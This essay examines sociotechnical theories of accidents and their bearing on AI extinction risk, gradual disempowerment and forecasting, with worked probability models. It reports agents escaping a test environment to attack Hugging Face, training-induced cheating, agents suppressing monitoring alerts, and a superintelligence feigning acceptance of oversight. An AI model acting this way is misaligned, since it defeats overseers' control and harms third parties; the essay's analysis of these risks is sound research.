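Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, agrees that a disaster can happen without any part breaking, but thinks better control can prevent it. For example, the Mars Polar Lander was lost in 1999, probably because its software registered a jolt from the unfolding legs as touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the surface. The sensors and the software each worked as specified. In Leveson's method, safety consists of limits that each level of an organisation enforces on the level below, from the legislature down to the operator, while information passes back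 up. After an accident, investigators ask which limit nobody enforced and why that seemed reasonable at the time.

*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military accidents, describes a case that fits Leveson's account better than Perrow's. In 1991 an Iraqi missile killed 28 American soldiers because a timekeeping error in a Patriot air-defence computer grew the longer the computer ran. The Patriot was complex and tightly coupled, but specialists understood the fault and had already written a patch. They did not hurry to install it because they didn't expect soldiers to run the computer for so long without restarting it. The contractors lacked information about how the army used their machine, which is the kind of gap Leveson's method is meant to find.

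### What the theories predict about superintelligence

None of these scholars was writing about superintelligence, so the table extends their theories to it.

| Theory | What it implies | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Social construction | The system's goals and powers partly reflect the groups that argued over its design | Developers who want very different things keep getting equally dangerous systems |
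| Momentum | Restraint is easiest early, before jobs, money and public services depend on AI | Governments can halt a huge AI industry as easily as a small one |
| Inherently political technology | Keeping superintelligence safely forces one kind of authority on every society | Societies with very different kinds of authority all keep it safely |
| Normal accidents | Closely linked AI systems eventually cause disasters, even if each is well aligned | Such systems run on a large scale for decades without one |
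| System safety | Enforcing the right limits can prevent disaster | A sound system of limits fails because the AI outwits it |

"Safe" has as much interpretative flexibility as the Ordinary had. An AI company may call a model safe if it follows instructions and refuses to help criminals. A customer may call it safe if it doesn't delete the wrong files. MIRI's staff mean that it would not kill people even if it could. Closure might come when companies and customers are satisfied, even though MIRI's problem is still unsolved, or when a company simply announces that its system is aligned. *Rethinking the Social Construction of Technology through 'Following the Actors'* says the theory's message is that any technology "could have been different". That is encouraging for the design of superintelligence, but a design that every influential group accepts can still be deadly.

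System safety has a different weakness. To enforce a limit, a controller needs a reasonably accurate idea of how what it controls behaves. MIRI's staff say developers lack one for current AI systems, and they expect the problem to get worse.

MIRI predicts evidence that would count against the first and last theories. But if MIRI is right about superintelligence, nobody would be left to collect that evidence, so researchers have to look for signs of it in weaker systems.

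### Rearranging the same agents

Three papers from autumn 2026 ran something close to the context test on current models. They kept the model fixed and changed the arrangement around it.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same tasks to single AI agents and to teams of nine, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. In each team, a manager divided the work among eight programmers, who could not talk to one another. One task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The agents had to try to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. There were 100 test patients, of whom 28 had sepsis, so reaching 95% meant treating at least 27 people. The average cost would then be at least

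(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose which to sacrifice. In a second task, they built a news recommender that was supposed to attract readers and avoid misinformation, and again it was impossible to do both fully. The table shows how much worse the teams did than single agents running on the same model.

| Model | Sepsis cases caught | Recommended articles free of misinformation |
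|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 points lower | 3 points lower |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 points lower | 12 to 17 points lower |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 points lower | 12 to 17 points lower |
| Opus 4.1 | About 5 points lower | 12 to 17 points lower |
| Sonnet 4.6 | About 1 point lower | 12 to 17 points lower |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A developer who tested only a single copy could not have predicted how a team of copies would behave.

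Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have observed in bystanders who each wait for someone else to help. They had another model read the agents' records and note whether anyone had tested the finished sepsis program on real data, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Mythos Preview's teams did all three less often than its single agents. Across the five models, single agents caught about 24 percentage points more cases than teams, but the difference fell to about 4 points after adjusting for these three behaviours. The behaviours explained the gap on the news task less well.

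Neither peer review among the agents nor a group chat reliably helped. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole program's safety and have the manager write down what safety required. Teams arranged this way caught about 32 percentage points more sepsis cases than ordinary teams. A similar remedy worked when teams of Opus 4.1 agents wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients, though most of the other models had smaller gaps to close on that task.

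In those teams, all the agents worked for the same client. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that serve different people who need the same resource. They built 77 scenarios in four settings and compared one agent acting for everybody with a team in which each person had their own agent and the agents could communicate. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the settings.

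| Setting | Measure | One agent for everyone | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | Value of work done, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Programmers sharing a queue before a deadline | Value of work done, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Urgent patients at a fully booked clinic | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

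The fourth setting was group orders and bookings, where one person made a special request, such as an early meal because of medication. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as a team did.

The teams failed in different ways. In the computing setting, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In group orders, an agent often completed the purchase before reading the message containing the request. The remedies that worked also differed by setting. Adding a leader helped the researchers' agents, but putting one in charge of the checkout barely helped group orders. Blocking the purchase until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of the previously failed Opus 5 orders, compared with 46% when Paliskara and colleagues simply reran them. In the clinic, firmer instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success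 rate to 95%, above that of the single agent.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports an even cleaner comparison. Groups of nine agents had to spread themselves across services with limited capacity. Each agent received a number. Two conditions used the same full set of numbers and instructions, but in one, all members of a group had the same number, and in the other, they had different numbers. With two of the models, groups with different numbers used much more of the available capacity, although the agents chose each service at nearly the same overall rate in both conditions.

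For these outcomes and these models, context matters. A hospital that bought one of the models could use it as a single agent or as nine agents and a manager, and would miss very different numbers of patients. A defender of the extinction argument could reply that these are two different technologies. That is partly a question of what to call the technology, but the hospital would have bought the same model either way.

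Conclusions about superintelligence are much harder to draw from these results, because the agents were trying to do their jobs and could not have overpowered anyone. A safety lead is effective because the other agents accept its decisions, and a superintelligence with the wrong goals might only pretend to accept them. The results are not especially reassuring about institutions either, since the teams did worse under an ordinary division of labour that many companies would adopt without thinking about it.

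### One attack, two explanations

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. Hundreds of agents that should have been isolated found ways to cooperate, got out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives two kinds of explanation for the incident.

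One explanation is that the agents were trying to pass the test. Many were stuck on problems that no OpenAI model had ever solved, but they rarely gave up. Training had sometimes rewarded cheating, and complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. Agents also took up goals from one another, although some saw what the others were doing and refused to join in. Nobody had told them to attack another company. MIRI's staff would recognise their second and third premises here, because training for long, hard tasks had made the agents persistent in pursuing something the developers had not intended.

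The other explanation concerns OpenAI, which had not given these tests the safeguards it uses for customers. It had programs that monitor a model's written reasoning but was not running them on these tests. It thinks the current version of these programs would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. One team had noticed warning signs in late May, but the people who led the response to a related problem in early July did not know how significant those signs were.

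California relied on the second explanation when it sued OpenAI in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes a statement in which the attorney general, Rob Bonta, blamed a culture that puts growth ahead of safety and said this was one of 80 known incidents. Boone's Associated Press report, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), gives the reply of OpenAI's spokesman, who said the state seemed to be singling the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. Both sides have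 an interest in their explanation, since the state needs to show that OpenAI was at fault and OpenAI looks better if the whole industry has the same problem.

The explanations can both be true. After the attack, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise its infrastructure during these tests, and found that the instructions and software it uses for customers can reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. As a made-up example, suppose an attack had a 50% chance of happening under the conditions in July and a 0.5% chance with those protections, and that better training alone would also have reduced the chance to 0.5%. Either change would then have removed 99% of the risk, so someone dividing the blame would assign 99% to the model's goals and another 99% to the lack of safeguards.

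This is no more paradoxical than a fire that needed both a spark and dry wood. One can sensibly ask what would have happened if the wood had been wet, but not what percentage of the fire was due to the wood.

California has the better explanation of why this attack happened when it did, since OpenAI already had the protections and had decided not to use them. It is less useful for predicting what happens with stronger systems. It would support an optimistic forecast only if safeguards remained as effective at reducing the risk as models became more capable. Boone reports that the lawsuit itself cites reasons to doubt this, including OpenAI's statements that agents working inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

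Social explanations can leave as little room for chance as technological ones. The state's explanation is rather deterministic because it presents the attack as the "predictable result" of a certain culture, which implies that any company with the same culture and similar models should expect a similar attack.

### A theory of bicycles and a machine that acts

By 1993 Winner had become frustrated with the social construction of technology. STS Infrastructures' *Upon opening the black box and finding it empty* quotes his complaint that its practitioners showed "an almost total disregard for the social consequences of technological choice". In his view, they carefully explained why one design was chosen over another, then lost interest in how the chosen design affected people's lives. He also thought that looking for relevant social groups misses people who never had a say. This omission matters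 a great deal for extinction, which would kill people who had never used AI and prevent later generations from being born.

The method has another limit, which its founders chose. Pinch and Bijker took from the sociology of science the rule that a scholar should explain true and false beliefs in the same way. Their example was the belief in X-rays and the belief in N-rays, a form of radiation that a French physicist announced in 1903 but that does not exist. The rule keeps historians from assuming that people accept true ideas just because they are true. But a scholar who follows it can explain why MIRI's staff believe that superintelligence would kill everyone without showing whether they are right, which a government deciding whether to ban superintelligence needs to know.

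Superintelligence poses a newer difficulty for social constructivism, which grew out of cases like bicycles that do not act on their own. Brey (2005), a philosopher of technology, observes that the theory seems incompatible with treating artefacts as agents, because it reduces their supposed properties to what social groups do and how they interpret things. This reduction works reasonably well for the "macho" Ordinary bicycle, but it is much less convincing for a system that can find a way round a rule while the groups are still discussing what the rule means. MIRI's argument is largely about this difference between artefacts that act on their own and those that do not.

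One constructivist reply is that you cannot change a technology's consequences without knowing how its design came about, so constructivist work is a necessary first step. Some constructivists have also gone well beyond that step. Feenberg's *Critical Constructivism* describes a political version of the approach, which studies particular designs and the public controversies they cause, along with wider problems such as climate change. This largely answers Winner's complaint about consequences.

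Constructivists can point out that an AI system's power to act comes from people. Its developers give it computers, tasks and access to networks, and companies decide what to connect it to. The agents in July could do so much partly because OpenAI had left openings for them. Scholars close to constructivism, notably the French sociologist Bruno Latour, treated objects as actors long before AI agents existed. In Latour's example, a speed bump makes drivers slow down as a police officer would.

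The reply about permissions is convincing for present systems, which still depend on their developers' machines. It becomes weaker the more a system can get for itself, and the agents in July had already gained access that nobody meant to give them. The speed bump example is less helpful, because a speed bump does not move when drivers learn to swerve round it.

### Socially shaped does not mean safe

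The most common error with sociotechnical accounts is to infer that an outcome will be safe, or at least manageable, because society helps to shape it. Excellent institutions might cut the chance of extinction from 99% to 60%, which would refute the outcome claim but still leave a risk no sane person would take.

Society can also shape a technology without anyone being able to steer it. No official decided that London should have ten electrical frequencies. IG Farben's bargain with the Nazis followed from a series of business decisions that each probably looked sensible to the engineers and managers who made it. Perrow, who put social organisation at the centre of his explanation, concluded that nuclear power and nuclear weapons were so dangerous that people should abandon them.

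## Catastrophes brought about through institutions

Several researchers think AI could lead to catastrophe without seizing power, because companies, governments and ordinary people would gradually hand power to it for understandable reasons. Jedlička calls these accounts technologically deterministic even though they consider institutions.

### Harm without an accident or a villain

People who work on AI policy often divide its dangers into accidents, in which a system does something its makers did not intend, and misuse, in which someone deliberately does harm with it. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) adds structural risk, which arises when a technology changes people's incentives. It illustrates this with a well-known but disputed explanation of the First World War. In this account, European armies relied on railways with interlocking timetables, so a government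 had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. That made waiting dangerous, even though the trains worked as designed and nobody misused them.

AI might similarly weaken nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI made it much easier to find hidden submarines and missiles, a government that only wanted to defend itself might escalate first in a crisis for fear of losing its weapons. If that led to nuclear war, AI would have helped cause it even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

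Incentives also affect how safely people build AI. After an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing their unit.

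Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest asking whether the danger would have been much lower if one person had behaved differently. If not, it is better to ask why the situation was so dangerous, as someone studying an avalanche might ask why the slope had become so steep. Structural risk is a rather loose category. *clarifications about structural risk from ai*, an online post that builds on their article, notes that it overlaps with accidents and misuse. The Uber crash, for example, was plainly also an accident.

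A structural risk can still be avoided. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point to the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, and to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. In both cases, governments together changed incentives that none of them could have changed alone.

### Why institutions have looked after people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of a catastrophe of this kind. It argues that economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well because people can influence them deliberately, by voting, striking or shopping elsewhere, and because these systems have needed people to do the work. Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate how much this need matters because nobody has ever seen a society without it. AI that did nearly everything better or more cheaply than people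 would remove this need.

Such a catastrophe could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, so aligning individual systems would not be enough to prevent it. It also would not require a sudden leap in AI ability.

Critch and Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes an earlier version of the idea. Companies that operate without people gradually take over mining, manufacturing and finance, until they can sustain an economy by trading with one another. People would then have nothing to offer in exchange for their survival, and the companies' pollution or demand for resources could kill them.

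About 60% of American GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Companies grow coffee and build houses largely because workers earn money and want to spend it on these things. Kulveit and colleagues expect this link to weaken as AI replaces workers. A firm that insisted on human oversight would lose business to faster firms that did not. People would also stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, which would make workers easier to replace.

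At first people might live very comfortably while controlling a shrinking part of a growing economy, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet their basic needs. Only absolute disempowerment leads directly to extinction, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why the comfortable stage would not last.

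Culture has also depended on people, because ideas need someone to believe and repeat them. An idea that destroyed its believers usually disappeared with them. Harmful ideas could last much longer if AI systems wrote, spread and read most text. A small example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. People wrote about Sydney online, their writing became training data, and models from other companies can now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

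Finally, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator needs police who will obey. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence did much to bring about public education and voting rights, and helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies. States funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them, and the same might be true of a state funded by taxes from AI companies.

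Norway is a familiar exception. It was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that a country's existing institutions can matter a great deal. But this is only a partial answer, because Norway still taxes its citizens and needs them to work.

### How one failure spreads to the others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems may not correct each other. They say a government that taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income would solve the economic problem by making people depend on the state just when the state had stopped depending on them. A government that protected people from manipulative AI would have to decide what counted as manipulation, which would give it more control over what they read. Companies could also spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

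An obvious objection is that people would own the AI and receive the profits, so they could be richer and more powerful than ever. In a podcast interview with Wiblin recorded in August 2025, David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, replied that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but mostly missed out on the new wealth. He admitted that he had no conclusive argument against people keeping a small share for ever, but he still puts the chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100 at 70–80%.

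A small share of an enormous economy could support everyone in comfort. But ownership has value only while courts and police enforce it, and in this scenario people would no longer staff either. The argument therefore gives good reason to think people would be vulnerable, but less reason to think they would lose everything.

### A collapse made of smaller harms

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts decisive risks with accumulative ones. A decisive catastrophe is a sudden event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. In an accumulative catastrophe, AI causes many smaller disruptions that weaken society until it collapses from a shock it might once have survived.

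Her example is a scenario she calls "the perfect storm MISTER", an acronym for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and lost trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In it, by 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. American-led and Chinese-led blocs have separate financial systems. Fake videos and propaganda have made sensible public debate almost impossible.

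An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Governments cannot coordinate a response, partly because so few people trust them, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Kasirzadeh argues that each of these problems might be manageable alone but would make the others harder to deal with.

If she is right, inspecting the few companies that build the most advanced AI would miss much of the danger. She wants many bodies to monitor different parts of society and share what they find, as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about gradual loss of control. It finds no single agent or event to guard against, so much of the work of prevention would be managing how society adopts AI and making sure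 people can still meet their needs.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can become a global one. This interconnection makes a worldwide collapse more believable, but it doesn't show that the collapse would be permanent. Blackouts and wars could kill billions and still leave survivors who rebuild. Her scenario could plausibly lead to a terrible disaster, but extinction is much less certain.

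### What Jedlička says is missing

Jedlička welcomes Kulveit and Kasirzadeh's attention to politics and economics, but objects that they model positive feedback, which amplifies a change, and leave out negative feedback, which counteracts it. A thermostat uses negative feedback when it turns off the heating in a warm room. A social equivalent would be voters responding to a wave of layoffs by electing a government that restricts automation.

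He lists several mechanisms that could redirect events. The table gives his examples, with replies that Kulveit or Kasirzadeh could make, mostly from their own papers.

| Mechanism | Jedlička's example | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| People act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true | Customers who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and ruin it | AI will increasingly supply the information on which people base their beliefs |
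| People organise | Machine-breaking by the Luddites; screenwriters' demands for protection from AI | A strike works only if the employer needs the strikers |
| Early choices become hard to reverse | Railway gauges | Dependence on AI could become hard to reverse too |
| Countries develop differently | European regulation; Chinese state control | Countries that hold back may lose power to those that don't |
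| People resent losing their freedom | A backlash against controlling AI carers | Others will grow attached to AI companions, as Jedlička accepts |

He is not quite fair to the papers. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice what was happening and stop it, and they devote a section to whether institutions could keep one another in check. Kasirzadeh's graph of rising risk includes temporary recoveries, and a note mentions negative feedback that might contain a crisis. In her account, people also resist surveillance, but governments respond by increasing it.

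These accounts include no successful resistance. Jedlička is right that this omission needs an argument, because people have sometimes forced governments and companies to change course.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that revolutions have been possible partly because soldiers and police can refuse to fire on a crowd. A government with AI surveillance and autonomous weapons would not need their cooperation, and might stop a protest before it began. Duvenaud expects unemployed people to have the time and motive to protest constantly. He thinks a government that let them would collapse, so governments would crack down, and resistance would be the immediate cause of people losing their freedom.

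That reply works only if the machines are ready before the revolt. Jedlička observes that many of the workers now threatened by AI are highly skilled and may be better at organising than earlier workers. They also still have jobs, so they can strike.

### Whether resistance changes the ending

The disagreement can be put into a simple made-up model. Let s be the share of society's important decisions that AI makes, and suppose that competition alone would make s grow by 20% a year. Resistance slows this growth, but becomes weaker as society needs people less. The yearly growth rate of s is then

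20% − R × (1 − s)

where R is the strength of resistance while people still make all the decisions.

If R is 10%, AI's share of decisions always grows. Early on, it doubles in about seven years rather than four, so resistance delays the outcome but doesn't change it. If R is 25%, resistance reduces AI's share only if it begins while AI makes fewer than 20% of the decisions. After that, it is too weak to stop the share from growing.

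So people could fight back, as Jedlička argues, and still lose, as Kulveit argues. To settle the matter, one would need to know how strong resistance is compared with competition and whether it would come early enough, but neither paper measures this. Jedlička accepts that some of his paths end in disempowerment and that a failed revolt could entrench those already in power.

Resistance would also have to succeed in more than one country. Kulveit and colleagues fear that if some countries gave up the economic benefits of AI, the most powerful economies would be the ones whose people had the least influence. This is the competitive pressure that Dafoe described. Jedlička replies that countries respond differently to technology, and he expects the European Union's welfare states to cope better with job losses. That is plausible, but their success would have to last despite competition from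 abroad. China is a weaker example, because a state can control AI tightly while its people have very little control over the state.

### Luddites, railway gauges and kings

Jedlička offers his historical cases as illustrations rather than exact precedents. They show that people resist, but not clearly that resistance changes the outcome. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects were often short-lived. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the textile industry kept mechanising.

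Over the following century, however, British workers won shorter hours, legal trade unions and the vote, and lived with the machines on much better terms than the early mill owners had offered. This supports Jedlička, but it also supports Kulveit, because workers won these things partly by striking in factories that could not run without them.

The railway case is weaker. In 1846 the Gauge Act settled a British dispute over gauge, the distance between the rails. In the United States, the Union's victory in the Civil War helped the same gauge replace more than twenty others. Politics therefore affected the choice of gauge, but both countries would have had railways anyway, with much the same effects on trade and cities. The American example is also evidence against the idea that differences between places last, since the other gauges disappeared once people wanted trains to run from one company's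 lines to another's.

The railway example does support Jedlička's point that early decisions can bind later generations. A law requiring human judges and police might be fairly easy to pass while people still do those jobs, but almost impossible after machines have replaced them.

Duvenaud's favourite comparison for humanity's future is the British monarchy, which once held real power and now holds little more than the title. The comparison involves more conflict than he suggests, because the change took a civil war, the execution of Charles I and the overthrow of James II. Britain therefore went through the kind of upheaval that Jedlička expects, and its monarchs still became figureheads.

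### Is gradual disempowerment a deterministic theory?

By the context test, Kulveit and colleagues are not determinists about the outcome. They call disempowerment a substantial risk, say people can still intervene, and suggest taxes on AI revenue, mandatory human oversight and faster democratic processes. They also say nobody has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping disempowerment. That is pessimistic but compatible with thinking that some societies would escape if they acted in time.

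Jedlička uses the word more broadly, partly to mean a way of writing scenarios in which the author extends current technical trends and gives other actors little to do. This is a fair criticism of Kasirzadeh's scenario, where almost every human response makes matters worse. But a scenario only has to show that something could happen. She presents hers as a thought experiment, and a story in which people prevented the disaster would not have illustrated her point.

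### Forecasts that change what they predict

Jedlička's most original idea is about how forecasts affect what they predict. The sociologist Robert Merton used the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a belief that becomes true because people act on it, as in a bank run. Kulveit's account includes one, in which workers stop training because they expect AI to take their jobs. A self-defeating forecast fails to come true because people who believe it prevent what it predicts.

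Many writers use "technological singularity" for the point at which AI advances so fast that it transforms society. Jedlička proposes a separate "social singularity", a rupture that people cause because they expect the technological one. Their reaction would have to go beyond protests or slow regulation and be strong enough to redirect AI development, and it could come years before any superintelligence existed. It might prevent superintelligence altogether, or the warnings might go unheeded and superintelligence arrive anyway.

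He does not say when such a rupture would happen or how likely it is, and notes that revolutions often surprise even their participants. His caution is reasonable, but it makes the idea hard to test. Gradual disempowerment takes years, so a revolt could interrupt it partway. In a sudden takeover, a social singularity would matter mainly by stopping anyone from building the machine, so it bears on the building claim rather than the outcome claim.

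Self-defeating forecasts create a puzzle for anyone who publishes a probability. Suppose the chance of extinction would be 90% if nobody expected it, and that public alarm reduces it. If everyone believes a published figure f, let the true chance be

p = 0.9 − 0.8f

An honest forecaster sometimes has to allow for the effect of the forecast. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that announcing a 90% chance of catastrophe causes so much alarm that the true chance falls to 18%. Announcing 18% would reassure people, and the chance would rise to about 76%. Only a forecast of 50% would stay correct once everyone believed it.

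MIRI mostly avoids the puzzle because its forecast, like Kennedy's about nuclear weapons, applies only if governments do not act. A successful ban would therefore leave the forecast untested. Something similar happened with the "millennium bug", a fault in computers that stored years as two digits. Programmers spent years fixing it, little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people still argue about whether the danger had been exaggerated. Engineers could at least test an unrepaired computer by setting its clock forward, but nobody can safely run an equivalent test on a superintelligence.

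A warning can also fail to prevent what it predicts, or even help bring it about. Critch and Krueger worry that too many unreasonable alarms would make people stop listening, and that the subject could become tied to political parties, as climate change has. A government might also believe that superintelligence would be immensely powerful but not that it would be uncontrollable, and so hurry to build it first.

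People who publish a forecast to prevent a disaster have a motive to exaggerate the danger, because a more frightening number may produce more action. Soares stopped paying into his retirement account about a decade ago, which is some evidence that he, at least, means what he says, though his sincerity does not make the forecast accurate.

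## A worked calculation of how much social context matters

A forecast of extinction combines judgements about politics, training and conflict in one number. Splitting the number up shows where a forecaster thinks society could change the result. In a given social context c, let b be the chance that someone builds superintelligence, m the chance that it is misaligned if someone builds it, and t the chance that a misaligned superintelligence takes over and kills everyone. Then

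P(E | c) = b × m × t

and all three factors can vary with c. The outcome claim is about m × t, the chance of extinction once superintelligence exists. The formula leaves out some routes to extinction, such as people using an obedient superintelligence to kill everyone, so it gives a slightly low figure.

### A racing world and a restrained one

Suppose that in one world companies and governments race to build superintelligence, and in another they agree on limits, inspect each other and prepare defences. The numbers below are illustrative.

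| | Racing world | Restrained world |
|---|---|---|
| Someone builds superintelligence (b) | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| It is misaligned (m) | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| It takes over and kills everyone (t) | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Extinction if someone builds it (m × t) | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| Overall risk (b × m × t) | 0.378 | 0.048 |

No factor is much more than twice as high in the racing world, but the factors multiply, so the overall risk is nearly eight times as high (2.25 × 2 × 1.75 ≈ 7.9).

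Reducing only b to 0.4 in the racing world would cut the overall risk from 0.378 to 0.168. Leaving b at 0.9 and reducing the other two factors to their restrained values would instead cut it to 0.108. Someone who believed these numbers would have good reason to work on alignment and defences even if a ban were impossible.

Suppose m is 0.97 and t is 0.98 in both worlds, which is closer to what MIRI's staff believe. Extinction is then 95.1% likely in either world if someone builds superintelligence, which just passes the context test with ε at 0.05. But the overall risk is 0.856 in the racing world and 0.380 in the restrained one, only because b differs between them. This view is therefore context-independent about the outcome of building superintelligence but strongly context-dependent about the overall risk.

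The outcome claim is also very demanding, because m × t can reach 0.95 only if both factors are at least 0.95. If they are equal, each must be about 0.975. Even if misalignment were certain, a critic could defeat the claim at this threshold by showing that a misaligned superintelligence had a 10% chance of failing to kill everyone.

### MIRI's figure and Carlsmith's

MIRI's figure of "upward of 90%" is for a world without an aggressive near-term policy response. No factor can be greater than 1, so b, m and t must each be above 0.9 in that world. MIRI's staff seem to think they are. They would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away, and they consider the odds of aligning a superintelligence built in the next decade extraordinarily low.

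The figure alone does not commit them to the outcome claim at the 95% threshold. For example, b could be 0.98 and m × t 0.92. They give no matching figure for a world in which governments do respond, so readers can't tell from their essay how much they think politics matters.

Carlsmith gave a probability for each of his six premises in 2021. They fit the three factors roughly, as the table shows.

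| Factor | Carlsmith's premises | His estimates | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | Building the systems is possible and affordable; there are strong incentives to do it | 65%, 80% | 52% |
| m | Safe systems are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones; some deployed systems seek power and do great damage | 40%, 65% | 26% |
| t | Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power; this is an existential catastrophe | 40%, 95% | 38% |

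Multiplying the three products gives about 5%. The comparison with MIRI is inexact, because Carlsmith's figure covers any permanent loss of power by 2070, and his systems need not be superintelligent. But MIRI's figure is at least 17 times higher, and raising b from Carlsmith's 52% to 100% would less than double his figure. The rest of the disagreement is about what happens once such systems exist.

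Nearly all of Carlsmith's estimates depend on assumptions about society. In putting the third premise at 40%, he allowed for regulation, liability and public backlash, which would make companies wary of deploying doubtful systems. He put the fourth at 65% partly because climate change had made him pessimistic about international cooperation, and he expected the less responsible developers to proceed, putting pressure on the others. On the fifth, he thought governments might finally act after a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

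He did not put much weight on the result. When he tried low and high guesses for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. All these figures predate ChatGPT and are now mainly of historical interest.

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, gives newer estimates of the risk of an AI takeover under different social conditions. He describes five plans that need progressively less support from governments and companies. Under Plan D, a small team inside a company works on safety with limited computing power, and under Plan E hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort. He puts the risk at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These are one researcher's judgements, and a takeover need not kill everyone. But Greenblatt is very worried,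 and he still thinks institutions could change the risk more than tenfold.

### Four ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, starts from four ways people might survive, whereas most calculations start from a story about how people die. Each of the four ways would lower one of the three factors.

| Survival story | What saves humanity | Social or technical | Factor |
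|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientists never manage to build extremely powerful AI | Technical | b |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | Social | b |
| Alignment | The systems' goals give them no reason to destroy humanity | Mainly technical | m |
| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | Both | t |

Social context also affects alignment. Cappelen and colleagues point out that companies want AI workers that promote the company's success, and that companies are often in conflict with one another. Developers may therefore train systems to work for some people against others, as their paying customers want. Cappelen and colleagues also suggest that treating AI systems as partners, and perhaps giving them rights, could make conflict with them less likely.

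Cappelen and colleagues calculate the risk by multiplying together the chances that each safeguard fails if the earlier ones have failed. They do this with the estimates of several imaginary people. The table regroups their numbers to separate the chance that extremely powerful AI arrives from the chance that it then destroys humanity.

| Imaginary person | Powerful AI arrives | It destroys humanity if it arrives | Overall risk |
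|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 25% | 25% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 72% | 30% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 66.5% | 72% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 81% | 81% | 65.6% |

None of these people accepts the outcome claim at the 95% threshold, not even the pessimist, who gives each safeguard only a 10% chance of working. The alignment fan and the cultural plateau fan almost agree about whether powerful AI will arrive, but they disagree about what happens if it does. The cultural plateau fan expects a worse outcome in that case, despite having more hope of a ban.

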